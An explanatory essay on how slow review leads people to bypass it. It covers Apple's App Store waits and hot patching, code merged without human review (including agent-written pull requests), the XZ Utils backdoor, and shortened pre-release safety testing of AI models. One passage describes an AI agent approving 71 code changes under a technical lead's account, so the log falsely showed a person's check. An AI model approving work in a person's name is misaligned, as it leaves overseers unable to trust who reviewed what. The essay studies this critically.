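In May 2015, developers waited an average of 8.8 days for Apple's decision. A year later the average was 1.95 days, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Gruber (2016). Both figures come from AppReviewTimes.com, which collected times that developers chose to submit. The 2016 average was based on only 328 reports (MacRumors, 2016), and the monthly figures varied widely. The average was a little over five days in December 2015 and 14 days in January 2016 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Apple’s App Approval Process Just Got A Lot Faster*). But the improvement lasted. According to Runway, AppReviewTimes.com closed in March 2019 because its owner thought long and unpredictable waits had largely ended.

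Apple announced no change of policy in 2016, so outsiders could only guess why waits had shortened. Gruber wondered whether Apple had hired more reviewers or lowered its standards. Phil Schiller had taken over the App Store a few months earlier, so the company may have started to care more about developers' complaints. TechSpot (2026) reports that developers added 890,000 new apps in 2016, a record at the time, so a fall in demand can't explain the change. Apple must have increased its review capacity, spent less time on each app, or both. The number of new apps per year then fell by 46 percent between 2016 and 2024, which probably helped keep waits short.

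The long waits had shaped how people worked. Chris Maddern, whose company had done work for Uber, told Bloomberg that his team organised much of its iPhone development around a one-week release cycle. Under that system, a developer who found a crash on Monday might have to leave users with it until the following week.

### How an app changes after review

Developers change installed apps in three main ways. The simplest is to change what the app displays. Many apps include web pages or data from a server, and the developer can change either at any time. Apple isn't expected to review every change of this kind, such as each new restaurant rating on Yelp.

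Developers can also include a feature in the app but leave it switched off. Each time the app starts, it reads settings from the developer's server, and the developer turns on the feature by changing them. TechBeacon's *End of the iOS hot patch* quotes Arthur Sabintsev, then a lead iPhone developer at The Washington Post, who considered this acceptable because Apple analyses the whole program, including the dormant parts. Although an automatic scan can detect a forbidden function, a reviewer trying out the app won't see a screen that is switched off.

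These switches also make apps safer. A developer can turn on a new feature for a few users first and turn it off within minutes if it fails. But a developer who uses a switch to hide a feature from the reviewer is bypassing review.

The third method, hot patching, replaces the app's instructions. Many apps contain a component that runs scripts, so a developer can put a new script on a server for the app to download and run. React Native, a popular system for building apps largely in JavaScript, makes this easy. A React Native app ships with one set of scripts and can check for a newer set in the background after it opens.

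Services such as Rollout.io could also change the compiled part of the app. Programs written in Objective-C, long Apple's main programming language, look up many functions by name while running, so a downloaded script could name a function and replace it with another. A reviewer couldn't know which functions the app would eventually call, since the names might arrive months after the review.

### The 2017 crackdown and the present rules

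In March 2017 Apple began warning developers whose apps contained such tools. Developers posted the warning in *Message from Apple Review*, a thread on Apple's forum. Apple objected to code that could change an app's behaviour after approval and told developers to remove it before submitting their next update. It also warned that an attacker who intercepted the connection could send the app a malicious script, even if the developer was honest.

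Many recipients didn't know what they had done wrong. Some had installed Rollout.io without using it, and others suspected a third-party advertising or analytics package. Lightrun's *App Rejected from App Store* describes a rejection on 17 March that the developers eventually traced to a mapping package and to JSPatch, another hot-patching tool, rather than to React Native. Apple's licence at the time allowed apps to download scripts if Apple's own software ran them and they didn't change the app's main purpose.

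The present rules are looser about downloaded code. In early 2017, guideline 2.5.2 said that apps could not download code at all. The version in force in April 2026 forbids only code that "introduces or changes features or functionality". *Apple rejected*, a thread among users of the app-building system Expo, also quotes a later licence that expressly lets apps download scripts. A script that only repairs a crash therefore seems to be allowed, while one that adds a feature isn't, and many cases between the two are open to dispute.

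Apple also lets apps offer small games, chatbots and plug-ins that aren't part of the reviewed program, as long as the developer takes responsibility for them and gives Apple an index of them. The guidelines ban dormant features and require developers to describe every new feature to the reviewer and make it accessible. Apple can enforce these rules only when it finds out about a breach. Trey Stout, the technology chief of an app company, told TechBeacon that Apple could hardly require apps to download only data, because nobody can prove that data won't act as instructions.

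### Was delay the reason for hot patching?

CloudBees, which later bought Rollout.io, describes the product as a way to shorten the update cycle when time is short, such as when fixing bugs. One developer in the 2017 thread said his company had used a similar service to send users several critical fixes immediately, but never to change what the app did. Alex Fishman, who founded a company that makes bug-reporting tools, told TechBeacon that the old review times could be "devastating for a brand dealing with a bug".

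But hot patching was still common enough in March 2017 to provoke a crackdown, almost a year after waits had dropped to about two days. If developers had used it only to avoid delay, many should have stopped by then. They may have kept the tools out of habit, or because two days is still a long time when an app crashes every time it opens. A downloaded fix also reaches people who never install updates, and reviewers can't reject it.

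Fishman thought the ban might even improve quality. A developer who knows that a fix will take another day has more reason to look for bugs before release. Removing the wait might therefore lower quality slightly, since some developers would test less.

### The 2026 surge

Since 2025, AI tools have allowed people who can't program to make apps by describing them. The Information reported in April 2026 that the number of new apps had risen 84 percent in a quarter. The Next Web presents this as growth within a single quarter, but Mobilegamer.biz calls it a year-on-year rise. The year-on-year reading fits better with data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which found that iPhone app launches were 56 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, and about 55 percent higher in January 2026.

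Developers who submitted apps in March 2026 reported waiting 7 to 30 days or more, mostly before a reviewer opened the app, according to The Next Web. Briefly's *Developers warn flood of vibe-coded apps could slow Apple approvals* reports that James Steinberg, a New York cat sitter who makes apps with AI, had waited about six weeks for review of a new one. *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (Tsai, 2026) collects dozens of complaints from established developers, many describing waits of five days or more for Mac apps. The podcast-app developer Marco Arment wrote in August that most reviews were taking at least six days and that the slowdown had begun suddenly about a month earlier.

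Apple disputed that reviews were getting slower. In April it said that it processed 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours, that it had handled more than 200,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks, and that the average review took 1.5 days.

Apple's figures and developers' complaints can both be accurate. If 10 percent of 200,000 weekly submissions take longer than 48 hours, that is 20,000 slow reviews a week, more than enough to fill Apple's forums with complaints. An average of 1.5 days is also consistent with some very long waits. In August, a developer in the forum thread *Waiting for Review since July 30, 2026* (2026) quoted an email in which Apple said it reviewed half of apps within 24 hours and over 90 percent within 48. Under those figures, as under Apple's October figures, the slowest tenth could still be waiting six days or more on average.

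The same average means that at most 5 percent of submissions can have taken 30 days or longer, because 5 percent at 30 days would by itself bring the average to 1.5 days. Thousands of developers may have waited a month, but waits that long can't have been normal. The range of 7 to 30 days seems to come from people who were annoyed enough to post about their waits.

The long waits also fell mainly on new apps and, often, Mac apps. One mid-sized studio told Mobilegamer.biz that updates to its five-year-old game were as quick as ever, and Apple said it had given priority to updates of existing apps. 9to5Mac's *Developers seeing dramatically faster App Store review times on submissions* noted that in 2016 the Mac store had been the faster one, with an average of a day. A rejection can double the time, because the corrected app goes back into the queue. Apple counts this as two reviews of a few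 days each, even though the developer has waited more than a week in total.

Runway's tracker can't settle the matter because it publishes a truncated mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, and those are the waits in dispute. Its monthly averages for time in the queue in 2026, as listed by Choicely, show no steady rise: 14 hours 35 minutes in February, 6 hours 4 minutes in June, 12 hours 41 minutes in July and about 7 hours in September. The doubling between June and July does fit Arment's account of a sudden change.

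Still, Apple's denial is hard to accept in full. As Tsai pointed out, its website promised to review 90 percent of submissions within 24 hours, but in April Apple defended itself by saying it reviewed 90 percent within 48. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), a set of promises to the British competition authority that took effect on 1 April, sets a target of 24 hours again. Apple must publish the share of British developers' submissions that it reviewed within 24 hours and within four days. The first figures are due by the end of March 2027 and should be much better evidence than either the complaints or the averages.

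In the Apple forum thread *Unusually long "waiting for review" time*, a developer described resubmitting an app on 9 February 2026. It sat in the queue for 15 days, and the response came six minutes after the review began. One post is not enough to establish what usually happens, and six minutes may not have been a thorough examination. But if the account is accurate, nearly all of the delay was time in the queue, and doubling the time spent reviewing the app would have added only six minutes.

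By October the load had grown to 378,000 submissions a week, and Apple was still reporting an average wait of 1.5 days. A queue near its limit would have become far longer with that much extra work, so Apple must have added a lot of capacity. It told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded its use of automation and acted against repeated submissions with the same unresolved faults, but hadn't changed its standards. One small studio complained of seemingly automated rejections based on mistakes, such as treating a game as a copy because of its generic mechanics. If the software wrongly rejects good apps, it may wrongly pass bad ones too, and waiting times don't measure such errors. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran app review until 2016, has warned that the surge could let malware through.

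### Blocked updates to AI app builders

In March 2026, reports emerged that Apple had blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, two AI app builders. Apple removed a similar app, Anything, that month. Its makers had been unable to release updates since December. They offered to show users' creations in a web browser instead of inside the app, but Apple rejected that version too.

Apple says it has no rule against such tools and was only enforcing its ban on downloaded code that changes an app's features (Small, 2026, *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%*). This makes sense from a reviewer's point of view, because reviewers can't check an app in advance if it can turn into any other app. Critics suspected a commercial motive, because people who make their own tools inside Replit don't buy apps from Apple. A report quoted by Tsai says Apple took no action against a similar product, Vercel's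 v0, which suggests that it applied the rule unevenly.

Faster review would not have helped Replit or Vibecode any more than it would have helped Anything, but their customers may have cared about the wait for review. Someone who wants a small app for personal use can have it in minutes inside Replit but might wait weeks for it in the App Store.

### Did longer waits produce more unreviewed updates?

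Apple's and Runway's figures can't show whether delays lead developers to bypass review, because they count only submissions, and a developer who switches on a feature from a server submits nothing. Developers' complaints reveal more about motives, but most describe other reactions, such as asking for expedited review, telephoning Apple, or withdrawing the app and submitting it again. One Mac developer withdrew an app after ten days and got the next version through in 20 minutes. Another decided to wait and so couldn't time a price rise with the launch. Developers who bypassed review would have little reason to say so on a forum that Apple runs.

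A clear rise in unreviewed updates during 2026 wouldn't prove that review delays caused it. AI tools let developers write more changes, so both reviewed and unreviewed updates would have increased even if every review had taken only an hour.

Comparing Mac and iPhone reviews offers a better test. In October the developer Luc Vandal had an iPhone app approved in two minutes while the Mac version remained in review for days. Both versions had the same maker and competitors, and much the same features. If developers fixed more bugs from their servers on the Mac than on the iPhone when Mac reviews were slow, and the gap closed when Mac reviews sped up, delay would be the likely cause. The companies that deliver downloaded updates probably have the records to check this. Mac developers can also lawfully sell outside Apple's store, so some would leave it altogether, which would complicate the comparison.

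### Facebook and Epic

Waiting times did not cause two well-known bypasses of app review. In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook was paying people, including teenagers, up to $20 a month to install an app that monitored what they did on their phones. Facebook distributed it to iPhones with an enterprise certificate, which Apple issues so that companies can give apps to their own employees without App Store review. The year before, Apple had pressed Facebook to withdraw a similar app, Onavo Protect, because of the data it collected. Facebook therefore had reason to expect that Apple would reject the new app, however fast the review was. Apple revoked the certificate, which also disabled the apps that Facebook's staff used at work, and restored it about a day later.

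Epic Games submitted an update to its game *Fortnite* containing a payment system that it didn't mention to Apple's reviewers. On 13 August 2020, after Apple had approved the update, Epic turned the system on from its server. Players could then pay Epic directly at a 20 percent discount, and Epic avoided Apple's 30 percent commission. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic sued the same day. A court later found that Epic had broken its contract with Apple.

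Epic did the same thing in the Google version of the game, and Google removed that version too. Epic wanted to avoid the commission and challenge the rules in court, and it would have had those reasons even if both companies had reviewed apps instantly. But it used the same technique that developers use to release an urgent fix without waiting for review. A researcher who counted undeclared switches would therefore overstate the effect of delay unless they also recorded what each switch was for.

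People sometimes bypass a review because they have already failed it. After Apple rejected his drinks-tracking app, the filmmaker Stu Maschwitz used an AI tool to rebuild it as a web app, which doesn't need Apple's approval (MacStories, *How Stu Maschwitz Vibe Coded His Way Into an App Rejection*).

### Apple's own remedies

Apple lets developers with a critical bug ask for expedited review, provided they explain how to reproduce the fault. This should remove much of the excuse for hot patching if it works, but in 2026 it often seemed not to. Several developers in the forum thread *Unusually long “Waiting for Review” times this week* said that their requests had gone unanswered, and a studio told Mobilegamer.biz that even expedited reviews often took three to five days. Some of these developers may not have qualified, since being in a hurry to launch isn't enough. Apple has promised to publish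 the number of expedited reviews for British developers, but not how long those reviews take.

At its 2020 developer conference, Apple also said that it would stop holding up bug fixes over breaches of its guidelines, except legal ones. Apple now says that when reviewers find an unrelated problem in a bug fix, they offer to let the developer release the fix and deal with the problem in the next update, provided it raises no legal or safety concern. Deferring the problem is sensible because the existing version usually has it too, so blocking the fix protects nobody. Lex Friedman, quoted by Tsai, thinks Apple hasn't kept its word, based on developers' complaints. The developer Aaron Pearce, for example, waited a week for review of a simple fix to a Mac app that had been in the store for years. Apple then rejected it and asked for a demonstration video.

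Phased release limits the damage from a bad update. Once Apple has approved an update, the developer can have it sent automatically to 1 percent of users on the first day, 2 percent on the second, and so on up to everyone on the seventh. The developer can pause the rollout at any point, for up to 30 days in total. Review takes just as long, but fewer users have the faulty version while a fix is being reviewed. If a fault appears on the second day, most users still have the old version, so the developer has less reason to send out an unreviewed patch. The protection is incomplete because anyone who looks for the update in the store can still install it straight away.

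Friedman wants Apple to go further and trust developers with good records, so that reviewers can spend their time on likely scams. Commenters on Tsai's blog objected that Apple would run such a scheme badly or shut out small developers. Shoemaker predicts that Apple will charge for frequent updates and quick reviews, which he says it discussed more than once when he worked there. A charge would shorten the queue by discouraging submissions, but it would also give developers a new reason to make changes from their servers, which would be free.

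### Google Play

Google relies more on automated checks, though people examine some apps. The studios that complained about Apple in October 2026 said that Google's review times hadn't changed. But Google's process can be slower than Apple's for new developers. Choicely notes that anyone who opened a personal account after 13 November 2023 must test an app with 12 people for 14 days in a row before publishing it. Google warns that some reviews may take seven days or longer. It publishes no average, and the consumer group Which? has asked why it will report its average and median times to the British competition authority but not to the public.

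Google Play has let through a lot of malware, though it does better than other sources of Android apps. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, analysed security records from 12 million Android devices. Google Play accounted for 87 percent of all installations and 67 percent of installations of unwanted apps, a category that includes malware and aggressive advertising software. Its share of unwanted installations was large because so many people use the store, but an app from Google Play was less likely than average to be unwanted.

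Some attackers get past review by changing an app after it has been approved. In 2023 Google's security staff described a technique they called versioning, in which a developer publishes a harmless app and later makes it download malicious code from a server. Google and Apple both forbid this, and Google also scans apps already installed on people's phones. Against this kind of attack, the later scan is more useful than a longer review because the app contains no malicious code when it is reviewed.

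The difference between the two stores doesn't show how much Apple's slower review improves safety, because Android phones can install apps from many other sources, the two systems let apps do different things, and criminals choose their targets partly by how many people they can reach. Apple's reviewers also approved the fake LastPass app. To learn whether automated review misses more, someone would have to submit the same set of harmful apps to both companies and count how many each approves.

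## Code merged without independent review

GitHub and similar sites log who submitted, commented on, approved and merged each change. This is better evidence than Apple's records, which don't show what a developer changes from a server after review. Researchers can therefore count how often code is merged with no sign that a second person looked at it, but it is much harder to find out whether slow review was the reason.

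### Complaints about waiting

Slow responses were a leading complaint about code review long before AI agents arrived. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which response time was developers' biggest concern. Google tells its staff to expect feedback within 24 working hours, and its Chromium browser project sets a similar target. Projects that rely more on volunteers allow longer. Blender, which makes 3D graphics software, gives its developers three working days to reply, and Mozilla asks for an answer within a couple of days, or a week at most.

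A survey of Mozilla developers, which Kudrjavets and colleagues also cite, links delay to weaker review more directly. It found that developers sometimes considered a less thorough review acceptable if it got them a faster answer. The survey recorded this attitude but didn't count how often anyone acted on it.

Many people affected by slow review can't skip it. Open-source projects mostly give permission to merge code to people they already trust. Outside contributors can't merge their own changes, so they can only wait, complain or leave. One contributor to LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, wrote after a month's wait that almost anyone else would have given up by then.

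### Agent-written changes in public projects

Since 2025, coding agents have been able to write a change and submit it as a pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied how projects review these changes. The researchers sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and had received pull requests from both agents and people. They could retrieve 2,860 of the projects, with more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. The table shows who took part in reviewing the merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

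| Who reviewed the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person behind it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The gap in the first row is small, but the first two rows combined show a larger one. About 75 percent of agent-written changes and 52 percent of human-written ones were merged without a second person taking part. Whether that is a failure of review depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who asked for the change is an independent reviewer, but if the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work. Treating the agent as a tool seems safer, because a developer who asked for a feature wants it merged whoever wrote the code.

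These averages weight every project equally, regardless of size. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all pull requests, only about 14 percent of the human-written ones had no human review. In the median project, the figure was close to zero. Unreviewed merging must therefore be concentrated in projects with few pull requests, some of which probably have only one active developer and no one else to review the code.

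In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review, but by February 2026 this had dropped to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate for humans' pull requests. Projects that did skip review merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without it, compared with 41 percent of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think projects were choosing what to review according to how risky it looked. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, though, because a bad test can let later faults through.

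The trends give little support to the idea that longer waits drive people to skip review. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge a human-written change rose from about 5 hours to 8 hours, but the share merged without human review stayed about the same. For agent-written changes, the median rose from about 20 minutes to between 2 and 3 hours, while unreviewed merging fell. This is a weak test. Agents' changes may have taken longer because people had started reviewing them, and time to merge also includes the time the author spends on revisions. Still, if delay had a strong effect, the share of human-written changes merged without review would probably have risen.

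Researchers can also look for missing oversight by checking who merged each change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 agent-written pull requests with 6,618 human-written ones from the public AIDev collection. Among merged pull requests, the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5 percent of agent cases and 57.6 percent of human cases. Someone else may still have reviewed these changes, since in many projects the author merges after a colleague has approved.

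About two thirds of the agent-written changes in that comparison came from one product, OpenAI's Codex. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 agent pull requests from the same collection and found that at least 95 percent of those from Codex began with a commit from a human account. The account that submits and merges a Codex change therefore usually belongs to the developer who asked for it. Developers merged or closed 76.5 percent of Codex pull requests without a recorded review stage, compared with under 10 percent for GitHub's Copilot agent. This contrast partly reversed in an analysis of only 34 projects that used both kinds of tool, so differences between projects may explain much of it.

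When agents submit changes from their own accounts, maintainers can be stricter with them than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests in five projects where the same maintainers handled both. Almost all the agent changes came from one agent, Devin. When nobody except the author had approved a change, maintainers merged 61 percent of the human-written ones but only 12 percent of the agent-written ones. Most of those merged human-written changes had been merged by their own authors.

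In one example, from the project crewAI, an agent opened a pull request to delete two lines and make the program faster, but it stalled waiting for approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Since the code was the same, the length of the wait seems to have depended on who proposed the change.

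### Agents reviewing agents

Even a recorded review may not involve a person. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used the AIDev collection and found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests. Among those with a review, AI tools alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone reviewed 10 percent, and both reviewed the rest.

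Some projects in the sample had no human-written changes, which distorts the overall comparison, so Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects. There, 71 percent of agent-written changes had a review, compared with 65 percent of human-written ones. Their counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agent-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2 percent of their comments on human-written changes.

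Pull requests can still go unmerged when only AI reviews them. In the 3,109 pull requests covered by *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45 percent of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68 percent of those reviewed only by people. Much of the AI feedback was noise, and developers abandoned more of the changes that only AI had reviewed. Some of these may have been poor changes that nobody thought were worth reading.

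All these studies can overstate or understate how much review takes place. If a maintainer reads a change carefully in their own editor, discusses it with a colleague in a chat and merges it without leaving a comment, the log will show no review. But a recorded review may have been only a 30-second glance, as Chung and Hassan point out. Logs also show who merged a change but not who decided to include it.

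### Longer waits inside companies

The clearest claim that review times and unreviewed merging have risen together comes from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work and their use of AI. Faros used two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest. The median time to a first review rose by 157 percent, and the median time in review rose by 442 percent. Teams also merged 31.3 percent more pull requests without any review by a person or an AI tool.

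The last figure is hard to interpret because Faros gives no starting level. A rise from 1 percent of pull requests to 1.3 percent would mean much less than a rise from 30 percent to 39. The figure may also be a count of pull requests rather than a share of the total. If so, about half of the increase could reflect more merging, since developers were each merging 16 percent more pull requests.

Faros could use records it already has to test whether review delays are linked to unreviewed merges. If the teams whose waits grew most also had the largest rise in unreviewed merges, delay would be a more plausible cause. The report only relates each measure separately to AI use, which could increase both without one causing the other. Faros blames the quality of the code that reaches reviewers and argues that adding reviewers would not fix the underlying problem.

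LinearB, another seller of tools for managing software teams, also describes review as a bottleneck. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that teams merged AI-assisted pull requests at less than half the rate of those written without AI. Both companies have a commercial interest in finding problems their products can measure, although that doesn't make their figures wrong.

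In the academic studies, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's. This seems to contradict the vendors' findings, but Faros compared teams before and after they increased their use of AI, while the academic studies compared agents' changes with people's during the same period. They also covered different kinds of changes. Agents opened under 1 percent of the pull requests in Faros's data, so its figures mostly describe developers who write code with an AI assistant and then wait for a colleague. The academic data contain many Codex changes that merged quickly because one developer requested and merged them without having to wait for anyone else.

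A study by He and colleagues provides the best evidence on overload. As the load on each reviewer doubled at the company they followed, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and approvals without comment became twice as common. This is consistent with overloaded reviewers letting changes through. But the company was adopting AI reviewers over the same months, and some teams may have decided to rely on them even when a person had time to review. Developers didn't make more fixes after merging, so there is no clear sign yet that the missing human reviews did harm.

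Overloaded reviewers sometimes turn changes away rather than lower their standards. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Otherwise they were more likely to postpone the change, send it to somebody else or reject it. The paper also cites a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was an estimated 18 percent lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. In open source, then, reviewer overload makes it harder for newcomers to get anything accepted.

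### Approvals submitted by an agent

A small London company found that it could comply with a rule requiring a second person to approve code changes without knowing whether a second person had looked at them. The company, Bashi AI, is building software for analysing loans, and its technical lead examined his own team's records in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). Bashi AI was preparing for an audit of its security controls and required each change to the main version of its code to pass automated tests and have an approval from an account other than the author's.

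Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version met the rule, excluding routine bot updates. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. The agent first examined each change with an AI model and checked that the tests had passed. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of the 71, the change itself showed signs that an agent had helped write it.

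These 71 approvals show why nominal approval is so difficult to count. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and asked an agent to pass them on, and had left others entirely to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can say who decided each one, and the number that no person examined could be much smaller than 71. If the company had announced that agents could approve certain changes, as Meta does with some low-risk code, it would have been running a fast lane. It had not, so an auditor reading the log would have seen what looked like one person checking another's work.

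The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the company's two other engineers, but those approvals also varied in how much review they involved. One engineer told Manji that AI tools read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, after which he checked their findings and decided whether to approve. He usually read a good part of each change but not every line. His approval was more than nominal, but a person who checks only an AI tool's findings can easily miss problems the tool did not detect.

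The engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real financial data. One engineer ran the automated tests himself five times after they had passed, and one test failed three times. Rereading the change would probably not have revealed the failure. Reapproving a change after a routine update took almost no effort and added little.

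Delay may have encouraged the company to delegate approvals, but Manji doesn't give delay as the reason. Under the two-person rule, the team's three engineers were merging about 129 pull requests a week, and Manji was directing many agents at once. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it had risen from 1 hour to almost 22 as the rule came in, though a backlog and changes to the testing system contributed. Before the team worked under the rule, two thirds of merges had no approval from anyone but the author. Enforcing the rule produced more approvals, and reviewers asked for changes in 5 percent of pull requests instead of 3, so at least some of the added reviews had substance.

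Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. That would show who approved a change, but a person can still approve it without reading it. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that developers have told him their colleagues now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments on it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that an independent auditor pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. Because the auditor would examine only a sample, not every change would have to wait for an audit. The audit would also test whether people understand the work, which an approval is supposed to show. Bodkin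 and colleagues know of no AI developer that has committed to such a requirement, so its cost and effect are unknown.

### Approval from outside the team

Some companies add another layer of approval, from a senior manager or a board that meets to consider proposed changes. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, has studied the effects by surveying software professionals. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that respondents whose organisations required such outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers at delivering software. It found no evidence that the approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. An earlier DORA survey had also linked outside approval to slower delivery and found no link to failures.

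People far from the code may not be able to judge it well, so their approval may add delay but little scrutiny. DORA recommends review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests. In its 2023 survey, teams with faster code reviews had 50 percent higher delivery performance.

These are correlations in what people reported about their own organisations. Part of the link is true by definition, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often a team releases changes. A board that meets once a month will lower that score even if it catches serious faults. The failure rates are more informative, but a company may have set up its board because its systems were fragile or because it had an outage. If such companies would otherwise have had more failures than others, an equal failure rate would mean the board was helping. The surveys also didn't measure how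 often people avoided the board.

### The pressure on XZ Utils

Attackers can also use complaints about slow review as a tactic. For years, one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of free data compression tools included in many Linux systems. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project's releases and added a backdoor to the software.

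Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to the project's mailing list in October 2021. The following spring, an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining that such changes took too long, writing that "Patches spend years on this mailing list." Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related project still had a maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that this was an unpaid hobby. Kumar pressed for a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

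Jia Tan was publishing releases by March 2023. A release in February 2024 contained malicious code that would have let the attacker run commands on many of the affected computers through a common remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the code in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems, so few computers in ordinary use were at risk.

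Kumar and Ens seem to have had no other presence online. Investigators widely suspect that the attacker controlled both accounts, but nobody has proved it. Their complaints worked because the delay was real and they sounded like the frustrated contributors that every slow project has. Collin responded reasonably by sharing the work with the person who had been most helpful.

Delay gave the attacker an argument for becoming one of the people who approved changes, but it did not motivate the bypass. The attacker wanted to insert malicious code and would have had to get past even an instant review. Quicker handling of patches would have weakened the attacker's argument, though someone willing to spend more than two years on the attack might have found another. Closer reading of the code might also have missed the attack. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and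 part of the script that activated it appeared only in the release packages, not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look.

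## Shortened and skipped tests before AI model releases

AI companies publish no records of their pre-release model tests comparable to GitHub's logs, which show who approved each code change and when. Most of what outsiders know about the time allowed for these tests comes from employees and testers who talked to reporters, and occasionally from sworn testimony.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to examine new models. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.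 No law in the United States or Britain required the tests, so the decision was OpenAI's own.

OpenAI was then about a week from the planned release of its o3 model. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a quote from the original story by one person involved in testing the model: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Another source said the GPT-4 tests had revealed dangerous abilities two months into testing.

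If GPT-4's testers had stopped after a week, they would presumably have missed those abilities. A later team might find the same abilities much sooner, because it could start with methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent. Comparing one week with six months also exaggerates the difference, since OpenAI spent the same six months training GPT-4 to behave more safely.

The sources had a more specific complaint about fine-tuning. A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the knowledge. To find out, testers train a copy of the model further on specialised material and measure how much it can then help with dangerous work. This requires a purpose-built dataset, outside experts and computing time. OpenAI had promised such tests, but The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had run them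 only on older, less capable models. The safety report for the newer o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. That report is public, so readers can check this part without relying on anonymous sources.

OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

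Testing a checkpoint saves time as the FDA's rolling review does, by starting the examination before the product is finished. But the sections a drug company submits early are normally complete, whereas a model can still change after its tests. If the later changes are small, the risk is probably small too. OpenAI could check this by repeating a few of the most important tests on the final version.

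OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that nobody had set a standard for procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

The argument that automation shortens testing is reasonable for some tests. A program can put thousands of questions to a model in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Automation helps less when a test depends on outside experts or on training a special copy of the model. OpenAI could support its argument by running the automated tests on the original GPT-4 to see whether they find in days what people took two months to find.

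The sources blamed demand and competition for the hurry. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and the Investing.com summary adds the Chinese company DeepSeek. But if thorough tests had taken only two days, OpenAI would have had little reason to cut them, so the time they took probably contributed too. The reports can't show how much each factor mattered.

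Within days of the story, OpenAI reduced the range of dangers it tests for. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer assess before release whether a model could persuade or manipulate people, for example to influence an election. It planned instead to rely on its terms of use and to monitor for misuse after release. This deferred review, which OpenAI announced, reduces the work before a launch, whether or not the company intended to save time.

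### One week for GPT-4o

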